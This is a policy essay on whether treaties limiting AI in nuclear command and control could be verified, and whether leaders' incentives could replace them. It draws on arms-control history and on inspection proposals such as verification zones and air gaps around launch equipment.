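# Arms control for AI in nuclear command: whether it can be verified, and whether leaders' own incentives can replace it

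## Nuclear command, AI and the two claims in dispute

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and machines by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmits or blocks the order. Specialists call it NC2, or NC3 when they include communications. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nuclear command and control uses computers throughout, from maintenance to missile warning. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one more way of programming a computer, as Herbert Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), so a state could in principle use it almost anywhere in its nuclear forces.

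Sceptics make two arguments against a treaty between rival states to limit AI in nuclear command. The first is that no state could check whether the others were complying. The second is that checking is unnecessary, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision to launch in human hands. Judging either argument requires some idea of how a launch order comes about and what AI would do in that process.

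### From sensor to weapon crew

The United States has published a fair amount about its procedure, which starts with sensors. Infrared satellites detect a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it in mid-flight, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from a US think tank. Staff compare these readings with one another and with intelligence reports. They look for two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, according to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook. For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, judges whether the data are valid. The commander's assessment then goes by emergency conference call to the president,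 the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds that it rests largely on policy tradition, usually justified legally by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), advisers may counsel the president but must then transmit the order and carry it out. Once the president has given the day's identification codes and chosen an option, officers in the Pentagon's command centre send encrypted Emergency Action Messages. These specify the targets, number of warheads and launch time, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a guide to the procedure. The crews of missile silos, submarines and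 bombers then act on the messages. The system has to meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement: a valid order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. These two aims conflict, because a change that makes it easier to fire quickly can also make it easier to fire wrongly.

Time is short in the worst case. Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, by the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Detection, assessment and the sending of orders use up part of this. Analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Neighbours have less.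 After India fired a cruise missile at a Pakistani air base in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that his country had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether it carried a nuclear warhead. (In other crises leaders might have days or weeks.)

Those minutes matter most to a leader considering launch on warning, which is firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons explode. If the report is false, the launch starts a nuclear war by mistake. US officials tend to call this "launch under attack". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that term misleading because the US missiles would still leave before any enemy warhead had detonated. No rule obliges a president to fire on warning. Defenders of the current posture note that the United States can ride out a first attack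 and reply afterwards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*.

What makes waiting possible is a second-strike force: nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Submarines are the standard example, because they are small and the ocean is large. Second-strike forces also underpin strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first. An attacker who knows that retaliation will come anyway has little to gain from surprise. (Su and colleagues define strategic stability more broadly, adding that no state should have an incentive to build up its arsenal.)

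Other states have different arrangements, and most disclose less about them. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds that authority. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software and applications for command-and-control systems, while the US term covers a whole infrastructure for warning, planning and force management. Treaty drafters would have to agree on a definition of NC3 before they could limit any part of it.

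### Where AI fits in the five functions

US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, uses this list to argue that AI will affect nuclear decisions in many ways at once.

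Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of the weapons and their crews. The obvious AI application is predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that technicians can replace it just before then. An error here might cause minor inconvenience. The second function is planning, in which staff write and revise the plans for nuclear use. Lin's example is software that finds the best flight path for a cruise missile. Planners can do this long before any conflict, so they have time to check the result.

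Situation monitoring is more delicate because, in the doctrine, it includes both warning of an attack and tasks that could help carry one out. It covers information about a state's own forces, its rivals' forces and possible targets. An AI system could merge data from many sensors to flag an incoming attack. Software could also search sensor data for a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, which could help a state attack them.

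Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons. AI would be used here for decision support, which means that a machine gives a warning, an assessment or a list of options, or other such output, to a human who decides. For example, software might propose courses of action to commanders in the lead-up to a war. A known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence.

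Force direction, the last function, carries out the decision by firing weapons, stopping an operation or disabling warheads. The extreme use of AI here is automated launch, in which a system, once switched on, can order or release nuclear weapons with no further human decision. Lin knows of no serious proposal to give a computer that decision, and he writes that in every known arrangement the national leader's order passes down a human chain of command.

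The usual safeguard against automated launch is a "human in the loop", a requirement that a person take part in the decision. This requirement is weak because it does not specify how much that person must know or be able to change. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is a human in the loop, but has no information except the machine's advice. "Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard, which requires that the person have the time, information and power to reject what the machine proposes. States have not agreed on a definition of it.

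Lin writes that it is not publicly known how any particular nation uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures, although he thought indirect integration, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, was almost certain. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes US, Chinese and Russian militaries racing to put AI tools into nuclear command systems as well as conventional ones.

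Some of the disagreement is probably about words. Shanahan himself quotes General Anthony Cotton, who as head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. Whether that counts as "direct" integration depends on where the system ends, which is unclear. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the US system alone, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into it. Su and colleagues find that numerous nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but do not find it directly tied to the warning networks that support launch on warning. None of these authors has access to classified programmes in all nine states, so the lack of evidence carries limited weight.

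### Four things a treaty might limit

A binding agreement is a treaty with legal force, whereas a government can drop a political pledge without breaking the law. Verification means using inspection, monitoring or intelligence to check whether another state is keeping an agreement. So far, states have made only political pledges on AI in nuclear command, including the November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

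"AI in nuclear command" is too loose a phrase to write into a treaty. It could refer to at least four things:

1. automated launch;
2. AI decision support, meaning assessments and options that help a leader choose what to do;
3. AI in early warning, meaning software that helps to judge whether an attack is under way;
4. AI that helps to find or attack a rival's nuclear forces.

Automated launch is the narrowest of the four, since it concerns only the last step in the chain, and banning it would leave the other three untouched. Decision support and early warning overlap, because leaders also act on warnings, but they call for different rules. An early warning can be checked afterwards against whether missiles were in the air. There is no such answer against which to check a recommended course of action, which is why Lin considers recommending one a poorer fit for AI than tasks with a measurable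 outcome.

The danger of an AI warning system also depends on the state's nuclear forces. Leaders with missiles in fixed silos may feel that they must launch them before they are destroyed, so a false alarm could be fatal. Lin observes that leaders without such vulnerable missiles would feel less pressure to fire after the same false alarm.

AI used to find a rival's weapons is largely outside the command system, in sonar processing, satellite imagery, cyber operations and drones, so the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists it separately from the danger of using AI to assemble a picture of the battlefield for leaders. Some of the worry is still about the future. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, argued for missiles on mobile launchers partly because AI and better sensors might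 one day expose American submarines. But Ukraine's AI-guided drones already damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025, as Su and colleagues recount. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a treaty among the nuclear powers would not have bound it.

This last kind of AI can also create demand for the others. A government that doubts whether its submarines or mobile missiles would survive may turn to launch on warning to make sure it can retaliate. It then has less time to decide, so it has more reason to want faster warning and advice. A treaty that dealt only with the launch order would leave that pressure in place.

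### Two separate claims

The first claim is that a treaty limiting AI in nuclear command cannot be verified. Lin calls such limits "fundamentally unverifiable", essentially because satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not what software its computers are running, and if a country were determined to cheat, inspectors could not trust the code it chose to show them.

The second claim is that leaders' own incentives can replace a treaty. Its main premise, from Peter W. Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), is that political leaders, elected or authoritarian, would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine. Singer still expects AI to raise the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that shorten the time to decide. His confidence in leaders extends to automated launch and partly to decision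 support, since he also doubts that they would blindly follow a machine's advice. The claim that incentives can replace a treaty across all four objects therefore goes further than his argument.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. Even if no inspection could reveal what software a state uses to search for enemy submarines, the state might have no reason to hold back, because it gains from finding them and its rival bears most of the immediate danger. Without verification or self-restraint, both states would be less secure than before. Lin's position is close to this. He rejects treaties as unverifiable and thinks nations can manage the risks of their own AI through self-restraint, but he does not claim that self-restraint will address the risk that an adversary will use AI to prepare a disarming first strike.

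The reverse is also possible. A treaty would be verifiable but change little if inspectors could confirm that a launch system requires human action and no leader would have built any other kind.

"Doing the treaty's work" also includes reassuring a rival. A verified treaty restrains a state and gives its rival evidence of that restraint. An incentive can restrain the state directly, but the rival has to infer this by guessing how a foreign leader thinks. Shanahan warns that the perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising, even if that perception is wrong. A leader who intends to keep control may therefore still frighten a rival who cannot confirm that intention.

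## Why limits on AI software are hard to verify

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues against a treaty, starting with AI that could help a rival carry out a disarming first strike. Both sides fear this, so both would have to give up such AI, and each would want strong evidence that the other had done so.

Earlier arms treaties could rely on outside observation because the weapons and their tests were usually visible. Most AI work has civilian aims and takes place indoors. Even inside the buildings, inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing unless they saw the code actually running on it, and Lin thinks a determined state could disguise its purpose fairly easily. He therefore calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command unverifiable. States would also have to give up civilian and military tools that might be very useful, so he advises them not to rely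 on such agreements to protect their forces.

The words "actually running" matter because a state could show inspectors a harmless program and use a different one in practice. Even the genuine code might not reveal whether a system complies, for a reason Lin gives elsewhere in the article. A person can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output. A machine-learning system, however, stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, called parameters, and people who examine them generally cannot work out what rules they represent. Two systems could run the same code and differ only in their parameters, with one trained to spot fishing boats and the other to spot mobile missile launchers. Inspectors could test a system on images, but they would have to guess which ones would expose the banned skill.

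Software is also easy to change. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past agreements for a US think tank, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out that a state could update its software after inspectors had left, quickly and on many machines at once. This would take far less effort than building missiles or enrichment plants. They consider inspections a weak solution without a way to overcome this problem, perhaps by monitoring software continuously or building the permitted function into hardware.

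A state that rushed untested software into its nuclear launch system would risk an accidental launch, or a valid order failing to get through. A state that wanted to cheat would more likely switch to software it had already tested somewhere inspectors never went. The testing would make cheating slower to prepare, but no easier to detect.

Lin cites Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for a similar conclusion, but they are less pessimistic than he is. They describe what makes military AI hard to control, but also set out steps that would make future agreements more likely to succeed. In their 2022 study, they call the hurdles significant but "not insurmountable in all instances".

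### What a random inspection would find

Inspectors must reach the right computer and recognise the banned software on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state declares 1,000 computers in its command system, 5 of which run banned software, and inspectors examine 100 at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the 5 is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996, or about 59%, so the inspectors reach at least one about 41% of the time. If they recognise the software only one time in five when they examine a computer running it, the chance of detection falls to about 10%.

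Examining more computers only partly makes up for a poor ability to recognise banned code. If a state hid banned code on 5 of 1,000 machines, inspectors who always recognised it would need to examine about 450 machines for a 95% chance of finding it. Inspectors who recognised it one time in five would have only a 67% chance even if they examined all 1,000. That figure assumes that each machine gives them an independent chance of recognising the code. If the state used the same disguise on all 5, inspectors who missed it once would probably miss it every time, and a search of the whole system would succeed about 20% of the time.

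Repeat visits would help catch a state that cheated carelessly. If inspectors always recognized the software, three independent inspections of 100 machines would catch the state about 80% of the time. But these inspections would not catch a state that removed the software before each visit or kept it on an undeclared machine.

### How much detection is enough

Whether a 41% chance of detection is enough depends on what a state gains by cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically with two states, one that could build up its arms in secret and one that could monitor it. If they make a deal, both avoid the costs of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use that saving to reward compliance.

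Leave aside the direct cost of cheating, which makes it a little less attractive. The condition under which a state will comply then comes down to

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G

p is the chance that cheating produces a working weapon within one period, and d is the chance that monitoring catches the attempt. S is the value of the deal's surplus, and G is what the state gains from the new weapon compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The state loses the surplus if it is caught, or if the weapon works and everyone learns of it.

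Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weapon is worth three times the surplus and that cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period. To satisfy the condition, monitoring then has to catch at least 22% of attempts. The inspectors with a 41% chance of detection would be good enough, but those with a 10% chance would not. If cheating's chance of success doubles to 20%, the required detection rate rises to 50%, and neither group would be good enough. Faster cheating therefore requires closer monitoring, which is a problem for limits on software.

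Lin has "high-confidence" verification in mind, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring only has to be good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. A treaty limiting something that states hardly want could therefore survive with weak inspections.

However, Coe and Vaynman's model makes AI treaties look easier to enforce than they would be, because it assumes that a newly armed state will reveal its weapon to gain bargaining power. A state that had learned to track a rival's submarines might do better to keep this secret, because the rival would change its patrols as soon as it found out. The state would then escape punishment unless monitoring exposed it, so monitoring alone would have to deter cheating.

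### What the inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's main claim is that more access often fails to fix weak monitoring, because inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also expose weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness to deter one side from cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. In some cases no level of openness meets both conditions.

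The trade-off is more severe when the object is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian equipment, because inspectors need more access to find it. The severity also depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not he had weapons, but senior US officials took his refusal as evidence that he did.

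Nuclear command is likely to be a severe case as well, although Coe and Vaynman do not discuss it. Inspectors looking for banned software could learn how crews check that an order is genuine, which communication links carry it and what happens when a link fails. If they saw the code, they might find flaws that would let an attacker break into the system. A rival that knew enough of this could try to block the order to retaliate, so the state's second-strike force might never fire even if the rival could not find any of its submarines.

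A government that was keeping the treaty would therefore have good reason to turn inspectors away, as Iraq did, and its rival would have trouble telling whether it was being cautious or hiding a violation. The inspections could also weaken the strategic stability that the treaty is supposed to protect. A state that believed its rival could block its order to retaliate would have more reason to fire early.

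States have sometimes agreed on inspections that protect their secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. US officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, they designed a narrower system in which inspectors would monitor one production site with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles made there. The Soviet leadership also decided that its military was resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real strength. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

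The INF sensor worked because the banned missiles differed physically from the permitted ones. No equally simple measurement distinguishes a computer running banned software from one running permitted software. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. Each side would have to trust that the monitor was honest and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, and the Iraqi inspections give little reason for such trust.

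Better technology may help verification less than expected. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses limits on training advanced AI models, which inspectors would verify by checking records of computer use. He argues that the analytical tools that help a monitor detect violations also help it infer other secrets from the same records, which it could store and reanalyze later with better tools. Fearing this, the inspected state hands over less, so the monitoring state becomes less certain and asks for more, which increases the fear. This is a prediction, since no such regime exists. But the worry applies more strongly to nuclear command, where a single inference about how orders travel could stay useful for years.

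### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, asking how easily an outsider could distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely each technology had spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. When both are true, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail.

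Five technologies were in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since 1970. States reached an arms control agreement on only one of them, biotechnology, with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, ran into this problem. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the US Space Shuttle because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Americans said that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, since systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections would disclose too much. Bad relations do not fully explain the failure, because in June 1979, while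 the space talks were making little progress, the two governments signed the SALT II agreement on ballistic missiles, which were much easier to tell apart from civilian rockets.

AI as a whole seems to fall clearly in the dead zone, but Vaynman and Volpe's data don't cover software inside a command system. They count only weapons and the platforms that carry them, leaving out components such as microprocessors and support functions such as communications. They say that most of the excluded technologies would count as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreements limit them. They also note that states had little to gain from such limits, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence of whether verification would have been possible.

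By contrast, the equipment that releases a nuclear weapon is specialised and has no civilian equivalent. Vaynman and Volpe find that states can accept intrusive inspections of a technology with few uses. Governments let international inspectors into civilian nuclear plants under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the visits revealed little about the rest of their military power. Launch equipment has equally few uses, but what inspectors would learn from it is far more dangerous because the equipment itself holds the secret worth protecting. Its narrow range of uses therefore makes inspection less reassuring than it was at power reactors.

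### A test ban, a missile treaty and a ban on germ weapons

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

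Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a calculation by seismologists. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification, who describes how opponents of a ban used technical doubts. One real worry was that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, and opponents could treat the possibility as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about hidden computers, since they could always suggest that there is another one.

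The test-ban negotiators had an easier problem in one respect. Suspicious tremors showed roughly where to look, so even three inspections a year could go to the most doubtful events. Banned software gives no such signal, so inspectors have to pick computers at random unless a spy or a defector provides a lead.

New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, limited the numbers of deployed missiles, bombers and warheads. These are much easier to find than software. A missile is large, expensive and slow to build, and it needs a silo, a submarine or a launch vehicle. To add a militarily useful number of missiles in secret, a state would have to hide a good deal of industrial activity, but it could make a hundred extra copies of a program in minutes.

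Limits on missiles were not always easy to verify, however. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. US intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites but could not tell military missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and facilities. The United States asked for inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. A few years later the two countries agreed on limits without inspections in the first SALT agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles had become easier to distinguish because they had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites.

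This disagreement matters for AI because no camera can photograph what a program does. If better cameras made missile limits verifiable, there is little hope of verifying limits on AI. If the way states built and deployed their missiles made the limits verifiable, states might be able to arrange launch systems so that an outsider could recognise a permitted one. A permitted system would need a physical sign of human control that was hard to fake. New START gives some support to this more hopeful explanation, since its inspectors visited specific military sites and by then nobody had to worry that a missile might pass for a civilian rocket.

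The Biological Weapons Convention, the closest parallel to an AI treaty, bans biological weapons but has no standing system of international inspection. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant full of commercial secrets. Negotiations to add a verification system failed, partly because of disputes over those secrets, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls. The technology was therefore only one obstacle, though it also made the politics harder.

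Researchers disagree about whether the convention counts as a success. Vaynman and Volpe call it flawed because of its verification problems. Scharre and Lamberth list the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, though they accept that some states have violated them. They judge an agreement by whether states hold back, as many have with these weapons. By that standard, a treaty can be worth having even if nobody can verify it well. But most armies have not found biological weapons very useful, and it would be rash to expect the same restraint with software that a state thinks might save or destroy its nuclear forces.

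### Testing the four treaty objects

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They find that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether it can work in practice. States weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering it causes and the instability it might bring, and military value usually counts for more. States have mostly given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which cause more suffering but are far more useful.

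For a limit to work, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, and they must be able to comply even in wartime. They must also be able to tell whether others are complying, though not necessarily through formal inspections. An agreement is more likely to work if it requires fewer states. Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status makes almost no difference, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Fear that the other side will respond in kind restrains them more.

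They do not apply these conditions separately to the four possible objects of a treaty on AI in nuclear command. Doing so gives roughly this picture:

| Object | What states would give up | How clear the line is | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | Little, if their forces can survive an attack | Fairly clear: no launch without a human decision | Perhaps crews and physical controls, but not software |
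| AI decision support | Faster staff work and advice of uncertain quality | Unclear: it runs from routine text tools to attack options | Almost nothing |
| AI in early warning | Possibly some minutes in which to decide | Partly clear: conventional software also processes sensor data | Radars and other large sensors, but not how software interprets their data |
| AI that finds or attacks nuclear forces | Possibly a decisive advantage | Unclear: the same tools serve conventional war | Ships, drones and some sensors, but not what the software looks for |

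Of the possible limits on AI in nuclear command, a ban on automated launch has the best prospects. "No launch without a human decision" is nearly as simple as "no gas", which Scharre and Lamberth use as their model of a clear rule. They also advise basing rules for a new technology on what a weapon is meant to do, because technical details soon go out of date. This ban would do so, applying equally to a neural network and a mechanical timer. Only nine states would have to join, and an agreement between two or three of them would already cover most of the world's warheads. A state with a secure second-strike force would probably have little temptation to cheat, so weaker monitoring might be enough. But a leader who expects an enemy to destroy the whole command system at the start of a war may see more value in automation.

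AI decision support is difficult to limit in almost every respect. Lin mentions officers who write reports on word processors that complete their sentences, a use of AI in nuclear command that nobody objects to. There is no natural place to draw a line between this and a machine that recommends a nuclear strike. A government might break the rule unintentionally if an officer consulted a commercial chatbot during a crisis. Violations would also be easy to hide, because advice can come from a computer anywhere in the country and reach the leader by telephone or on paper.

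Rival states have a reason to want each other's early-warning systems, unlike their submarine-hunting systems, to be reliable, since a false alarm in one capital endangers the other. But a ban on AI in early warning might not serve that shared interest. Software that resolves conflicting signals faster could give leaders more time to think, though Lin allows that AI might either speed up this work or make errors more likely. Inspection would also be exceptionally sensitive, because anyone who learned how a state's software filters radar data might learn how to slip a missile past it.

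A treaty is least likely to succeed in limiting AI that finds or attacks nuclear forces. The possible military gain is very large, and the software is nearly the same as that used to track ships, trucks and aircraft in an ordinary war. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems, which would carry out much of the finding and attacking, are all in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. An agreement among the nine nuclear-armed states would also not be enough, because other states can attack nuclear forces too, as Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian radars and bombers have shown. States could try to limit the visible platforms and leave the software alone, as earlier treaties limited whole classes of missile to avoid having to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But they would then have to give up many drones and sensors that they want for other reasons.

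Lin's argument therefore fits best where he begins it, with AI that threatens another state's forces. To extend his conclusion to every use of AI in nuclear command, he must also assume that any such limit would be a limit on software. That assumption holds for decision support and mostly holds for early warning, because the part that matters there is how a program interprets the data. Scharre and Lamberth are more hopeful about AI arms control in general, but they also say that a rival would probably be unable to observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command.

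Limits on automated launch may be an exception. A treaty could leave the software unrestricted and require a person to do something physical, such as turning a key or closing a circuit, before any weapon can fire. Inspectors would then examine equipment at a limited number of places, which is closer to what they did under the missile treaties. Lin could reply that a determined state would install a hidden bypass and connect it after the inspectors left. That objection is serious, but it concerns wiring and access to launch sites rather than the difficulty of reading code. Whether the requirement could be verified depends on how well inspectors could check for a bypass and whether they could do so without learning how to block a genuine order.

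## Inspection methods that have been proposed, and what they could show

Inspectors would have to read all the code in a nuclear command system to rule out AI everywhere in it, and no government would let them. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, instead proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control.

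Mittelsteadt points out that a machine such as a drone is a collection of subsystems for sensing, navigation, targeting, firing and so on. Sceptics tend to treat a weapon as a single block, in which a hidden AI program anywhere might fire it, but he argues that a program in the navigation computer matters only if it can send a command to the part that fires. He therefore divides the system into "quarantine zones", which stay closed to inspectors, and "verification zones", which are open to them. Inspectors assume that AI controls everything in the quarantine zones, and they trace where each instruction entering the verification zones comes from. The system fails the inspection if a firing instruction could come from a quarantine zone, and passes if it could come only from a person, through equipment the inspectors can see.

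Inspectors don't have to judge what a trained model will do if they can confirm that it has no way to reach the launch controls.

Sometimes a verification zone needs data from a closed part of the system. Mittelsteadt proposes sending all such traffic through a checkpoint, a small program that lets certain instructions through and blocks the rest. One version would let a navigation AI pass target coordinates to a weapon but stop it from sending the command to fire. Inspectors would have one short program to read, though the checkpoint might slow the system.

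Mittelsteadt calls his proposals "a list of possibilities, not answers" and leaves it to engineers to find out whether they work. He also assumes that a determined state could find ways to cheat. He borrows his standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who held that verification should catch militarily significant cheating early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit.

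### A launch-authorisation zone

Mittelsteadt illustrates the method with a drone, but it adapts fairly easily to a missile silo. Suppose two states agree never to launch a missile without a human decision, and one sends inspectors to the other's silos.

The states first have to agree on the zone's boundaries. It would contain the crew's launch switches, the circuit that fires the missile and any electronics between them. Early-warning computers, planning software and the communications network would stay in quarantine.

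The host then gives the inspectors a wiring diagram, and they check it against the equipment, cable by cable, for inputs it leaves out. They also have to find out what each known input can do. A cable that loads target coordinates from a planning computer is acceptable if a checkpoint prevents it from carrying a launch command. If an aircraft crew can also fire the missile by radio, the inspectors have to follow that path to the aircraft, whose launch switches become part of the zone.

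The launch order arrives through the communications network, which is in quarantine, so the inspectors must assume that an AI system could have written it. The order therefore has to go to a person rather than directly to the firing circuit. The crew could read it on a screen with no connection to that circuit, check its codes and then turn the switches.

If inspectors confirm all this, they can conclude that on that day, at that site, the missile could not fire unless people acted. That would not prove that the president or any other leader gave the order, because an AI system that could produce a valid message might launch the missile through an obedient crew. To rule that out, the states would need a second zone around the equipment the leader uses to authenticate an order, and inspectors would want proof that no computer along the way stores a copy of the codes. It is hard to imagine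 a nuclear-armed state opening its authentication process to a rival.

Where to draw the boundary is also a political question. Lin (2025) notes that promises to keep humans "in the loop" clearly cover the decision to launch, but may or may not cover assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. A government that preferred the narrow reading could limit the zone to the area immediately around the switches.

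### Looking for a bypass

The obvious way to cheat is to hide a bypass around the switches. Inspectors could test for one by connecting the firing circuit to a harmless dummy, leaving the switches open and feeding in many different signals to see whether anything comes out. But a bypass might respond only to a secret number. If the number had 64 binary digits, there would be about 18 billion billion possibilities, and inspectors trying a million a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. A visible break in the circuit would be much better evidence, because no secret number could close the circuit if the only way to close it is for a person to move a piece of metal by hand.

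Random visits also work better here than for software. A few computers may be enough to run a banned program, but a state that wants its missiles to retaliate without crews has to modify many launch posts. Suppose it has installed a bypass at 50 of its 100 posts. Inspectors who visit five posts at random have a 97% chance of reaching at least one of the 50. If they recognise a bypass only one time in five, their chance of finding one falls to about 41%. If the state had modified only 10 posts, they would have a 42% chance of even visiting one of them.

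These figures leave out launchers the state never declared and any bypass it installs after the inspectors leave. Seals on the equipment cabinets would help inspectors detect a later bypass, because a broken seal shows that someone has opened the cabinet. The seals would not reveal what is inside. But technicians need to open the cabinets for repairs, so inspectors would have to return each time or accept the host's explanation.

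Submarines are even harder to inspect. Inspectors could examine the launch equipment only in port, before the submarine left for weeks or months. They could not inspect it at sea without learning its location.

### Air gaps, one-way links and firebreaks

Several recent proposals would keep AI physically separate from launch equipment, which is simpler than sorting instructions. In July 2026, Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, proposed that AI used in early warning and launch systems remain "physically disconnected" from launch authority. He also wants states to build in automated "firebreaks" that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* recommends air gaps between launch commands and early-warning systems. An air gap leaves two systems with no way to exchange data, whether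 by cable or radio.

In September 2026 the Arms Control Association added that governments could hold technical talks on firebreaks, that military officials should report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors should check their practices. None of these proposals includes an inspection procedure.

Inspectors could check an air gap in a small room by tracing the cables and searching for transmitters. But warnings still have to reach the leader and orders have to reach the crew, so people would carry them across the gap by reading a screen on one side and acting on the other. An air gap therefore prevents a machine from firing a missile directly, but a person could still fire one in response to a false warning.

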